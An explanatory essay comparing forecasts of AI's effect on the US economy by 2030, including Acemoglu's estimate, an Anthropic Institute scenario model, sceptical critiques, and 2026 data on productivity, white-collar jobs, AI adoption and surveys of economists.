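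### Acemoglu's estimate, two years on

For small changes, Hulten's theorem offers a shortcut that works whatever the elasticity. The productivity gain is roughly the share of the economy's costs that AI affects, multiplied by the percentage saved on them. Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate multiplies the 4.6% of tasks he expected AI to take over by the 27% saving in labor costs, and then by labor's share of all costs, a little under 60%. The result is a productivity gain of about 0.7% over ten years.

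The result is only as reliable as the inputs. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares Acemoglu's paper with one that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel released the same year. Aghion and Bunel used the same formula with different inputs and reached a very different conclusion.

Korinek and colleagues give mid-2026 figures roughly comparable with Acemoglu's. The saving on each task has hardly changed. Field trials and data from leading firms suggest 26 to 36%, and Acemoglu's estimate was 27%.

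The share of tasks that AI can affect has changed much more. Acemoglu put it at 20% in 2024, before AI agents could do an hour's work on their own. By late 2025, people were already making significant use of Claude for tasks that account for 14% of work, on a measure that gives only half credit when Claude assists a person. The share that AI could do must be higher, because this figure covers only existing use of one product. Korinek and colleagues consider values from 20% to 50% for 2030.

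Adoption is still below the 23% that Acemoglu assumed for 2034. Korinek and colleagues estimate that people now use AI about 10% of the time on the tasks it affects, or for 1.4% of all work. With their mid-2026 figures, the formula gives a productivity gain of 0.25 to 0.4% so far. After about two years, that is already a third to a half of the gain Acemoglu projected for ten. His projection was reasonable for the AI of 2024, but it now belongs at the bottom of the range for 2030.

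### The Anthropic Institute's model

Korinek, Jones and their co-authors at the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's arm for research on AI's effects on society, built a model that makes such inputs explicit. Its three parts cover task automation, job search and innovation.

In the automation part of the model, a task such as reviewing contracts consists of millions of separate reviews. Even if AI can do the task, people use it for only some of the reviews, and those reviews cost less than before. In the model, robotics does not advance, and AI affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), which employ 62% of US workers.

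| | Acemoglu, for 2034 | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI affects | 20% | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI on them | 23% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4.6% | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Cost saving on that work | 27% | 26–36% | 26% | 36% | 55% |

The figures for 2030 are assumptions. AI does half of the work alone in the modest scenario, three-quarters in the substantial one and 90% in the extreme one. For every four tasks that AI automates, people gain two new ones in the modest scenario, one in the substantial scenario and none in the extreme one.

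The job-search part covers people displaced by AI, most of whom have to look outside the cognitive occupations, where their experience counts for less. In normal times, an hour spent searching in the other group of occupations is about 17% as effective as an hour searching in one's own. The modest scenario keeps that figure, and the other two lower it to 8% and 4%. Pay in cognitive work also falls too slowly to keep everyone employed, so firms lay people off.

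The innovation part of the model has little effect. A richer economy spends more on research, but ideas get harder to find and research still needs physical work. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6% larger than it would be without AI. Korinek and colleagues leave out the feedback from faster research to faster automation, and treat self-improving AI as part of the cost savings they assume. They say their estimate of the innovation effect is probably a lower bound, and more than one outside reviewer thought the model might understate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

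| January 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US GDP, at 2025 prices | $33.6 trillion | $34.1 trillion | $36.3 trillion | $44.4 trillion |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Labor share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
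| Average wage, compared with no AI | – | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |

The growth rates are changes in the logarithm of GDP. An economy growing at 15.4% on that measure is 16.6% larger after a year and doubles every 4.5 years, which is the doubling time Anthropic gives. Nearly all of the difference between the scenarios arises after 2027, so ordinary growth in 2027 wouldn't rule out any of them.

In the extreme scenario, workers receive 45% of total income instead of about 60%, but the economy is a third larger than it would be without AI, so workers as a group earn almost exactly the same amount. Owners of capital receive the entire gain. Pay in cognitive occupations is 11.5% lower than without AI, while pay in other occupations, where workers are now scarce, is 34% higher.

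More than half of the extra output in that scenario comes from an amount of extra capital that is hard to believe. By January 2030 the US has 56% more capital than it would have without AI. If capital would otherwise be 3.5 times GDP, or about $117 trillion, the extra capital comes to about $66 trillion. Adding that much in the three and a half years from mid-2026 would take $19 trillion a year on top of ordinary investment. That is about 60% of present US GDP and more than 25 times what the biggest cloud companies are investing in 2026. The same calculation gives $4.6 trillion a year for the substantial scenario and $0.8 trillion for the modest one. The modest scenario's figure is close to what those companies already spend.

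Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they assume more capital than five years of saving at historical rates would provide. They do so because most of the new capital would be computing equipment, which investors around the world finance and builders can install in a year or two. When they assume a much less responsive supply of capital, GDP in the extreme scenario is 21% higher than without AI instead of 32%, and the average wage is 9% lower instead of 10% higher. Even this version requires about $11 trillion of extra investment a year, which is very unlikely by 2030 because of the delays in building chip factories and power plants.

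### How the $44 trillion scenario became a forecast

Korinek and colleagues write that their scenarios "are not predictions", and Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) reported that Anthropic wasn't saying which was more likely. But Euronews' headline, *Anthropic says AI could bring both 15% growth and mass unemployment* (2026), describes only the extreme scenario. The word "could" makes the headline defensible, but readers would be unlikely to guess that growth is 2.4% in one of the other scenarios.

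Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, then discussed the figure on October 17 at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank in Bangkok. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Warns AI Could Transform US Economy by 2030*, the company's "internal forecast" suggested that US GDP could rise nearly 50%, to $44 trillion, "under favorable conditions". However, the model is public, and the conditions include 12% unemployment. EconoTimes doesn't quote Clark calling it a forecast, so the word may be the reporter's, but it does say he acknowledged that the projection was ambitious.

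The same outlet had accurately described the figure as the most extreme of three cases in *Anthropic Model Puts U.S. GDP at $44.4 Trillion in Extreme AI Scenario*, a day before presenting it as what the company expects. The rise of nearly 50% also overstates AI's effect. GDP in the model grows from about $31 trillion to $33.6 trillion without any AI, so AI accounts for about $11 trillion of the increase.

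### Moll and Imas's five assumptions

In their September 2026 essay, Moll and Imas list five assumptions that they think must all hold for double-digit growth to arrive soon.

Automation has to be fast and spread across the whole economy. Anton Korinek made a similar point to Michigan Public in *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026), saying amazing AI would have no economic impact if nobody used it. Going from 1.4% of work to the 30% in the extreme scenario would take more than four doublings in three and a half years. Most earlier technologies spread much more slowly.

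For AI to raise economic growth substantially, people also have to keep spending heavily on what it automates. Statisticians calculate real growth by averaging the growth of each product, weighted by its share of spending. If automated products make up 30% of spending and their output grows 40% a year, while everything else grows 2%, the economy grows 13.4%. If falling prices cut their share of spending to 10%, the same technical progress produces growth of only 5.8%.

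Moll and Imas expect spending to move towards messy jobs, goods that depend on a relationship with a person, and products that need scarce physical inputs. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), a podcast with Imas and the economist Phil Trammell, describes a similar shift after David Ricardo worried about machines in the early 19th century. Machines did take over most of the jobs of his time, but their products became cheap and people spent the savings on services. The assumption that spending habits stay the same seems the least likely of the five to hold for long, though they may not change enough to matter over three or four years.

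Someone has to buy the extra output, and firms have to invest to produce it. The economist Diane Coyle complains in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026) that few studies examine what higher productivity will be for. Demand could be a problem in the extreme scenario, where workers as a group have no more to spend than they would without AI. Growth could continue despite weak consumer demand if the owners of capital spent their gains on more data centers, but firms build data centers because they expect customers eventually. Korinek and colleagues leave shortfalls in demand out of their model, and the $19 trillion a year suggests that investment is a tighter limit than demand.

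The case for rapid growth also assumes that AI won't enable cyberattacks that destroy a lot of economic value. This assumption matters less than the others. An attack would have to destroy several percent of a year's output to bring growth down from 15% to single digits, and the recovery would raise growth the following year. Cyberattacks are a risk to people and firms, but a weak reason to expect slow growth over a whole decade.

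Finally, AI has to make technology improve explosively by automating research and development. METR found that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast, which makes this more plausible for AI itself. But better batteries and drugs require building factories and running clinical trials, which a faster AI can't speed up very much.

It isn't clear that all five assumptions are necessary. The extreme scenario reaches 15% growth with no robots, people doing 70% of the work without AI, and almost no increase in general innovation. Moll and Imas could fairly answer that it does so by assuming very large cost savings, probably from self-improving AI, and an enormous supply of capital. They might add that 15% growth is easier to reach in one year than to sustain. Still, multiplying separate probabilities for the five assumptions will give too low a figure, because they tend to hold or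 fail together and the economy can partly make up for the failure of one with more of another.

Their alternative of 4 to 5% a year is ambitious. In the best year of the dot-com boom, 1999, US growth reached 4.7%, so the economy would have to roughly match that year every year. It would also need about as much investment as in the substantial scenario.

Moll and Imas suspect that people in the AI industry extrapolate from their surroundings to the rest of the economy. In his newsletter, Import AI, Clark describes a paper that finds the US "AI economy" growing at 2,000% a year and examines why this is hard to see in GDP. Much of the reason is that the AI economy is small. An industry that accounts for 0.01% of spending and grows by 2,000% adds only 0.2 percentage points to GDP growth. It could add much more within a couple of years, but only if people shifted their spending towards it as its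 prices fell.

### What GDP would record

Trammell argues that once robots can do all kinds of work and build copies of themselves, either prosperity or GDP could grow explosively without the other doing so.

New products can hold down measured GDP growth. *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* gives an example of an economy whose yearly growth would go from 2% to 30% and eventually to 100%. Adding one new product holds measured growth at 1.5%, even though the product only makes people better off. People prefer the new product and move their spending to it, so the older, fast-growing product counts for less and less in the average. The example is deliberately extreme, but AI is likely to produce many things that nobody can buy today.

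More ordinary measurement problems affect the GDP figures for 2030. According to the IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026), GDP can overstate AI's immediate contribution because it counts the huge spending on data centers, and can understate the productivity gains that spread to other firms. GDP also largely misses what people do with AI at home. For example, GDP falls if someone uses a chatbot to draft a will instead of paying a lawyer.

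These errors run in both directions, so they can't rescue a forecast of explosive growth that fails.

### The case for explosive growth

The philosopher William MacAskill and two others are confident enough in explosive growth to have bet on it against Moll in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). The best arguments for their side concern how economists choose their inputs.

Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that the two groups disagree mostly because economists take weak links so seriously. His example is Jones and Tonetti's paper, which he cites as projecting that output will be 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might be detectable some time after 2100. Jones and Tonetti calibrate their model to the history of automation, and one of its two versions treats AI as a continuation of that history. However, past machines had to be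 designed separately for each kind of work. A system that could learn any office task would automate such tasks much faster, which would make the historical rate a poor guide.

Growth can accelerate despite weak links, even in simple models. *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) describes an economy in which production requires many tasks, all of them necessary. In this model, as automation gets cheaper, machines take over more of the tasks and the growth rate keeps rising.

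Investment might also respond more than it has in the past. Epoch AI's researchers built a model called GATE to bridge the gap between economists and AI developers. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that growth takes off more easily in GATE than they had expected, and that the model's results justify much larger investments in AI. If a data center paid for itself within a year, investors would try to spend far more than 3% of GDP on building them.

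These arguments are strong against the claim that explosive growth can't happen, but Moll and Imas don't make that claim. Both sides use much the same model. Moll and Acemoglu commented on a draft of the Anthropic paper, and its treatment of capital comes from earlier work by Moll. The two sides disagree about how quickly people will hand over tasks to machines and how quickly firms can build what the machines need.

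The sceptics have the better case for 2030. Investors may want to spend $19 trillion a year, but new chip factories couldn't open by then. The argument is much more even for the late 2030s, because firms would have had time to build the factories. The outcome would then depend mainly on whether AI and robots could take over the remaining human tasks faster than people shifted their spending towards those tasks.

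## Comparing the predictions with jobs, productivity and use in 2026

A prediction about 2030 usually implies something about the years before it. If AI is to do a third of all work by 2030, it must first do a twentieth and then a tenth, and employers will hire and spend differently along the way. Readers can check the prediction by working out the path a published statistic would follow if the prediction were right, then comparing that path with the figures so far.

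Anthropic's three scenarios hardly differ before 2028, so ordinary figures for 2026 can't rule out an upheaval by 2030, but they can be used to refute a claim that one has already happened. In September 2026, Jason Furman, who was President Obama's chief economist, described such a case at Harvard in a conversation with Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory (transcript in Chinese in 赵, *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”*). Furman said that a few years earlier, experts at a leading AI company had told him what models would be able to do by 2026 and that the jobs in question would basically be gone by now. They were right about the models, but unemployment was 4.1%.

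### Growth and productivity

US real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, after 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*. An annual rate is what growth would be if the quarter's pace lasted a year, so the economy grew by about 1.1% in those three months. A month earlier, BEA had estimated the third-quarter annual rate at 3.4%.

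Growth in a single quarter is too noisy to test a theory about AI. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) shows growth of 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025, 4% in the second and 0.2% in the fourth. In late November, forecasts for the fourth quarter were around 2.9%, according to *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026). Growth in the first quarter of 2026 was below 3.4%, so growth over the latest four quarters was at most about 2.5%, only slightly above the 2% that official forecasters usually expect.

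| Measure | Latest figure | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, third quarter, annual rate | 4.3% | 3.1% average since 1947 |
| GDP growth over four quarters | At most 2.5% | 2.0% usual medium-run forecast |
| Growth in output per hour over four quarters | 2.4% | 2.2% average since 1947 |
| Growth in output per hour since late 2019, per year | 2.3% | 1.5% from 2007 to 2019 |
| Unemployment, November | 4.0% | 4.1% in September |

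Labor productivity, or output per hour worked, is a better test than GDP because GDP can also grow when people work more. On December 8, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported in *Productivity and Costs* (2026) that productivity in the business sector outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020. Over the whole year it rose 2.4%.

Productivity has grown 2.3% a year since 2019, clearly faster than in the decade before. But that rate is close to the average since 1947, and much of the period since 2019 came before ChatGPT. McCrory pointed out that productivity has grown faster in the parts of the economy that use AI most. Furman wasn't sure whether AI had contributed half a percentage point since 2019 or nothing.

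The official data can't settle this yet. The mid-2026 figures from Anthropic's economists imply that AI has raised productivity by 0.25 to 0.4% in total. BLS revised its figure for productivity growth over the past year by 0.3 percentage points from the 2.1% it gave in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. An effect of the size economists expect by now would therefore be nearly invisible in the data, though one ten times as large would be noticeable.

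BLS also found that workers received 52.7% of the sector's output in the third quarter, the lowest share since its records began in 1947. Widespread automation would lower this share, but the share was already falling in the early 2000s. The 52.7% can't be compared directly with the 60% in Anthropic's scenarios, which use a different measure.

### Why building data centers raises GDP first

Statisticians add up GDP from four kinds of spending and subtract imports:

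GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

A data center counts as investment while a company is building it. Suppose one costs $38 billion, including $20 billion for imported chips and other equipment. Subtracting the imports from the investment leaves $18 billion, which is added to GDP even if the data center never serves a customer. GDP growth in this period is therefore evidence that investors expect AI to be useful, but it isn't evidence that AI has made anyone more productive.

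*US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that, in the first estimate for the third quarter, business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7%. Investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4%, and investment in software at 9.6%. Rainey also reports that housing investment fell at a rate of 3.3% as data centers crowded out home building. In Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), the economist James Hamilton noted that much of the AI spending went on imports, which made its net contribution to growth "more modest". He attributed most of the pickup in growth from the second quarter to inventories, the goods that firms had produced but not yet sold.

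The biggest cloud companies are investing nearly $700 billion in 2026. If that is 70% more than in 2025, the increase is about $290 billion, or 0.9% of US GDP. If half of the increase pays for imports and foreign sites (a guess), then by this rough calculation the rest adds a little under half a percentage point to US growth this year. Smaller AI companies and software would add some more.

Investment adds to GDP growth only when it increases. If the cloud companies spent $700 billion again in 2027, GDP would stay higher but their contribution to growth would be zero, and a cut would make it negative. The data centers would then have to raise GDP through what they produce. When an accounting firm pays for AI, statisticians deduct the payment as a business cost from the value the firm adds. GDP rises only if the firm does more or better accounting, or if the people it no longer needs produce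 something elsewhere.

### How many people and firms use AI

Estimates of AI use vary widely because the surveys differ in their questions and respondents. The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. About a quarter say yes, as do over 60% of computing and publishing firms, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). A firm counts as a user even if only one employee drafts letters with a chatbot, and small firms count as much as large ones.

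Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found in a third-quarter survey that 53% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported that AI had some effect on their operating profit, a share no higher than the year before.

| Survey | Who answers | What counts | Result |
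|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | US businesses | Any recent use | About 25% |
| Gallup | US employees | Use at least a few times a year | 53% |
| Gallup | US employees | Daily use | 16% |
| McKinsey | Companies | Any effect on operating profit | 37% |

People can cite the survey's 53% figure as evidence that AI is everywhere or its 16% figure as evidence that it has barely arrived, but neither measures how much work AI does. If the 16% who use AI daily did a tenth of their work with it and nobody else used it, AI would be involved in 1.6% of all work. Anthropic's economists estimate 1.4%, so AI can be widely used and still have a tiny economic effect.

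McKinsey's flat result is the hardest for those who expect rapid change to explain, since use of AI at work rose and the models improved enormously. One explanation is that companies must spend money reorganizing before they benefit. Economists call the resulting pattern a J-curve, because measured productivity dips or stagnates before it rises. McCrory said that large companies often keep the information a model needs in separate systems, and that AI may make little difference until they pay to bring it together. Furman offered himself as an example. He felt he had written 900,000 lines of code in six months that would make him more efficient for the rest of his life, but he had produced little else.

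The J-curve is a reasonable explanation for disappointing data, but it becomes less plausible the longer the data stay disappointing. If most companies still report no effect on profit in 2028, the simpler explanation will be that AI isn't very valuable to them.

### The missing white-collar jobs

Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The Labor Department also took 78,000 jobs off its earlier figures for September and October. But the monthly survey's margin of error is more than 100,000 jobs, so one weak month is little evidence of AI's effect on jobs. Unemployment fell to 4%, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

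The unemployment rate can miss a slowdown in hiring. A graduate who can't find an office job may take a restaurant job, or stop looking and go back to university, and neither counts as unemployed. That is why the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, looked at the number of white-collar jobs instead. Its November 2026 report with the group RAISE US, *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, found 1.5 million fewer of these jobs than expected. The report attributed the gap to workers "not being hired in the first place" rather than to layoffs.

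The figure depends on what "expected" means. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) says the researchers extended the 2005–2019 trend in white-collar employment to the present. On that trend there would now be about 33.4 million jobs, compared with the actual number of about 31.9 million.

The size of the gap depends on where the trend starts. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that the main white-collar sectors added 569,000 jobs a year from 2010 to 2019, a period that leaves out the financial crisis. White-collar employment has fallen by 700,000 since April 2023, from about 32.6 million. If it had grown by 569,000 a year since then, there would now be 34.6 million jobs, 2.7 million more than there are, assuming that both reports count the same sectors. A slower trend would shrink the gap. The fall of 700,000 doesn't depend on any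 trend, and it happened while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

The researchers name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. The hiring boom can explain why employment fell back towards its old path, but it can't explain on its own why employment ended up 1.5 million below that path. High interest rates could explain more, because they reduce business in finance and make it more expensive for technology companies to expand. The old path may also have been too steep for an economy whose workforce is growing more slowly.

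The timing also counts against AI as the main cause of the whole gap. Employment in these sectors peaked in November 2022, the month OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and no employer could have reorganized around the product that quickly. Coding agents became reliable only in late 2025. If AI is now the main cause, the gap should have widened faster since then.

However, the sectors' output has kept growing while their employment has shrunk. Gad Levanon, the institute's chief economist, argues that these sectors have become the main reason productivity has risen across the economy. AI would produce this pattern, but so would companies letting go of people they had never needed.

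Even if AI caused the whole gap, it would be a modest change for the country, because the missing jobs equal 0.9% of the labor force. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) reports 6.9 million unemployed people in November, or 4.0% of the labor force, which implies a labor force of about 172 million.

### Beginners and experienced workers

Studies that compare occupations give better evidence about AI, because interest rates and recessions affect all occupations to some extent. Researchers at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab examined payroll records through June 2026. According to the technology site Silicon Canals, they found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed jobs. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The gap among young workers came mainly from reduced hiring, as in the Burning Glass report.

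The 19% is a relative figure, so it doesn't mean that a fifth of young office workers lost their jobs. If employment fell by 10% in exposed jobs and grew by 11% in the others, the gap would be 19%. Remote work may also explain part of the gap. The jobs most exposed to AI are often ones people can do from home, and companies may find it harder to train beginners when senior staff work remotely.

Job advertisements show a similar pattern. Irwin and Brown report that in industries that use AI widely, the share of openings for beginners in the year to June was 3 to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while the share in the economy as a whole hardly changed. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Young workers were sold the idea that AI would let anyone do the job* that openings for beginning software developers fell 27% in four years while senior developers' pay jumped. The accounting firm PwC found that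 entry-level openings requiring senior skills had increased 35% since 2019 and that traditional ones had fallen 10% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Entry-level work didn't disappear, PwC finds with 'seniorization'*). Employers may therefore be raising their requirements as well as cutting positions.

Broader studies found much smaller effects. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records and found no significant effect of chatbots on pay or hours. The Budget Lab at Yale found no discernible disruption of the US labor market in *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025). Both studies predate the spread of reliable agents, so they are better evidence about chatbots than about the AI of late 2026.

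AI has probably reduced hiring of beginners in a few occupations, but its effect is still hard to separate from other causes. Amodei's warning about entry-level office jobs looks more plausible than it did a year ago, though there is no sign yet of the double-digit unemployment in Anthropic's extreme scenario.

### Changes outside the economy

Claims about society can be tested only when there is something to count, such as the number of people who use AI. More than a billion people, about an eighth of the world's population, now do. Four years earlier, almost nobody had used a chatbot of this kind. But a count of users gives equal weight to someone who asks for a recipe once a month and someone who relies on AI for companionship every evening.

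Schools have responded to AI partly by restricting it. In September 2026, New York City, the largest school district in the US, announced a ban on students' use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles, the second largest, announced a moratorium for all students, as Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026). These restrictions show that AI has already changed schools enough to provoke a reaction, and that institutions can refuse a technology their members already have on their phones.

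In the November 2026 midterm elections, candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. Transformer judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. By that measure, AI is still well behind traditional political issues.

Driverless cars are the clearest case of AI working in the physical world. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars give more than half a million rides a week and, by the company's own analysis, were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. Google began the project in 2009, but all of Waymo's driving by June 2026 comes to less than a ten-thousandth of the roughly three trillion miles Americans drive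 each year. In November, California barred the cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure, and Waymo paused its freeway rides nationwide. A technology can evidently be safer than people on average and still spread slowly, because it needs vehicles, local preparation and permission.

### The case for slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect most of AI to follow a similar course. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity and the internet did.

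They distinguish inventing better AI methods from developing useful products, and both from adoption and diffusion, the spread of a technology into wide and productive use. A new model can appear overnight, but a product built on it has to work reliably in one particular setting, and people then have to learn to use it. Diffusion takes longest because organizations, laws and habits have to change. Faster progress in AI methods doesn't make the later stages proportionally faster.

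Safety concerns are one factor that slows the adoption of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. After such failures, hospitals and regulators want evidence from real patients, which takes time to gather however capable the model is. Narayanan and Kapoor also note that 40% of US adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

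Electricity is their main historical example. Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882, but the economic historian Paul David showed in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electric motors still supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in US factories in 1899. They reached half only around 1920. Many factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines to suit the work and put them in cheaper, single-story buildings. Most owners did this only as they replaced old factories, and manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s.

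Most companies give employees a chatbot and leave the office organized as before, which resembles the early stage of electrification. ChatGPT will be eight years old at the end of 2030. In 1890, eight years after Edison's power stations opened, electricity had done almost nothing for factories.

### The reply that AI can help install itself

AI gained a billion users in about four years by reaching people through phones and computers they already had, without needing new wires to every building. McCrory acknowledges estimates that 20th-century general-purpose technologies took about 50 years to spread through the economy, but says AI is spreading much faster.

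AI can also do some of the work of its own adoption, whereas people had to redesign factories around the dynamo. An AI agent can connect old databases, document how an office works, rewrite outdated software and answer employees' questions about the new system. If models become good enough to join a company as a remote employee would, the company may not need to reorganize at all before it benefits.

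This reply is strong where the obstacle is technical, as with the scattered company data McCrory described. It is weaker where someone has to give permission or take responsibility, or where evidence takes time to gather, as in a clinical trial. An AI that meets a professional's standard on 41% of freelance projects also needs a person to check all of its work, so employing it isn't yet like employing a person.

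Electricity's forty years is probably too slow a precedent for AI, because much of that delay came from replacing buildings and machines. But heavy use of AI hasn't yet spread as fast as access to it. After four years, 16% of employees use AI daily, and AI is involved in 1–2% of work. The 2026 data fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account better, though they would also fit the early part of a much steeper curve.

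### What the data should show by 2028

The share of work done with AI should distinguish the two views soonest. Suppose it grows at a constant rate from 1.4% in mid-2026. To reach the 4% of Anthropic's modest scenario by January 2030, it would have to double every 28 months, reaching about 2.6% by mid-2028. To reach 12%, it would have to double every 13 or 14 months, reaching about 4.8% by mid-2028. To reach 30%, it would have to double every nine or ten months, reaching about 8% by then.

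Productivity should respond more slowly. McCrory estimates, from the time people save on tasks they give to Claude, that today's models could raise annual productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points if the gains spread through the economy over a decade. Adding that to the 1.5% annual growth from 2007 to 2019 gives 3.3%. Two full years at that rate would be hard to dismiss as noise. The other thresholds in the table are rougher judgments.

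| By late 2028 | If AI spreads like earlier technologies | If rapid transformation is under way |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work done with AI | About 3% or less | 5 to 8% or more |
| Productivity growth, two-year average | 1.5 to 2.5% | Above 3.3% |
| Employees who use AI daily | About a quarter | Around half |
| Companies reporting an effect on profit | Still under half | A large majority |
| Employment in exposed jobs | Weak mainly for beginners | Falling for experienced workers too |

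A recession would make the employment figures hard to interpret without output figures. Jobs and output both fall in a recession, but if AI is replacing workers on a large scale, employment in exposed occupations should fall while the industries that employ them produce more. A collapse in data-center investment could make the output figures misleading too, because GDP growth would drop even if companies were using AI more productively than before.

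Someone who expects AGI only in 2030 could accept every figure in the middle column and keep that forecast, since a capability that doesn't exist yet can't affect the data. The economic forecast would be harder to keep, because if AI did 2.6% of work in mid-2028, its share would have to double every five months to reach 30% by January 2030.

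## Reading surveys of economists, AI experts and forecasters

The figures for 2026 aren't enough to determine how fast AI will change the economy, so any forecast for 2030 relies partly on judgment. Surveys are the usual way to find out what informed people think, and they help correct for the most quoted forecasters, who tend to have bold views or a product to sell. However, the answers depend heavily on who takes part and how the questions are worded, and AI surveys have had trouble with both.

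### What economists expect

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, published in March 2026, Ezra Karger, Otto Kuusela and colleagues collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 who work on AI policy), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. People spent eight hours on it on average, and the researchers paid the experts $100 an hour, so the answers probably reflect much more thought than those in an ordinary poll.

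Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can. In the rapid scenario, AI is better than people at most cognitive and physical tasks, finishes years of research in months or days, and runs robots that can help in any home or factory. A capability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person, but nobody needs to have adopted it.

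On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Their combined 61% for the moderate and rapid scenarios was close to the figures for AI experts (62%), the public (59%) and superforecasters (55%).

Parts of the slow scenario are already out of date. In the fuller version that the Forecasting Research Institute wrote for a separate panel, AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems. That was a fair description of 2025, but it no longer fits now that a mathematician and an AI have proved the Riemann hypothesis. Robots and driverless cars have made less progress. The same respondents would probably give the slow scenario a lower probability today, at least for cognitive work.

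The median economist expected US GDP to grow 2.5% a year from 2025 to 2029, with an 80% credible interval of 1.0 to 4.0%. That is higher than eight of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues used for comparison, but only 0.1 percentage points above average growth from 2021 to 2025. Economists' forecasts for the separate scenarios were 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3%, which also average 2.5% when weighted by the scenarios' probabilities.

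The economists' most common explanation for why impressive AI would change growth so little was that earlier technologies took decades to spread. They also mentioned trade wars, an aging population, falling immigration, and shortages of energy and chips. The 20% of respondents with the highest growth forecasts wrote about scientific breakthroughs instead, according to the institute's own summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. A few of them doubted that US GDP would still be a relevant measure, or even that the United States would still exist.

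### What they expect if AI surpasses people

Respondents also forecast growth assuming the rapid scenario comes true. The ranges in the table are 80% credible intervals, shown where the researchers reported both ends.

| Group | 2025–29, all things considered | 2025–29, if rapid | 2045–49, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% (1.2–5.5%) | 3.5% (1.0–7.0%) |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 5.3% (2.3–9.3%) |
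| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% (2.0–6.0%) | 4.0% (1.0–7.0%) |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 4.5% (2.5–7.1%) |

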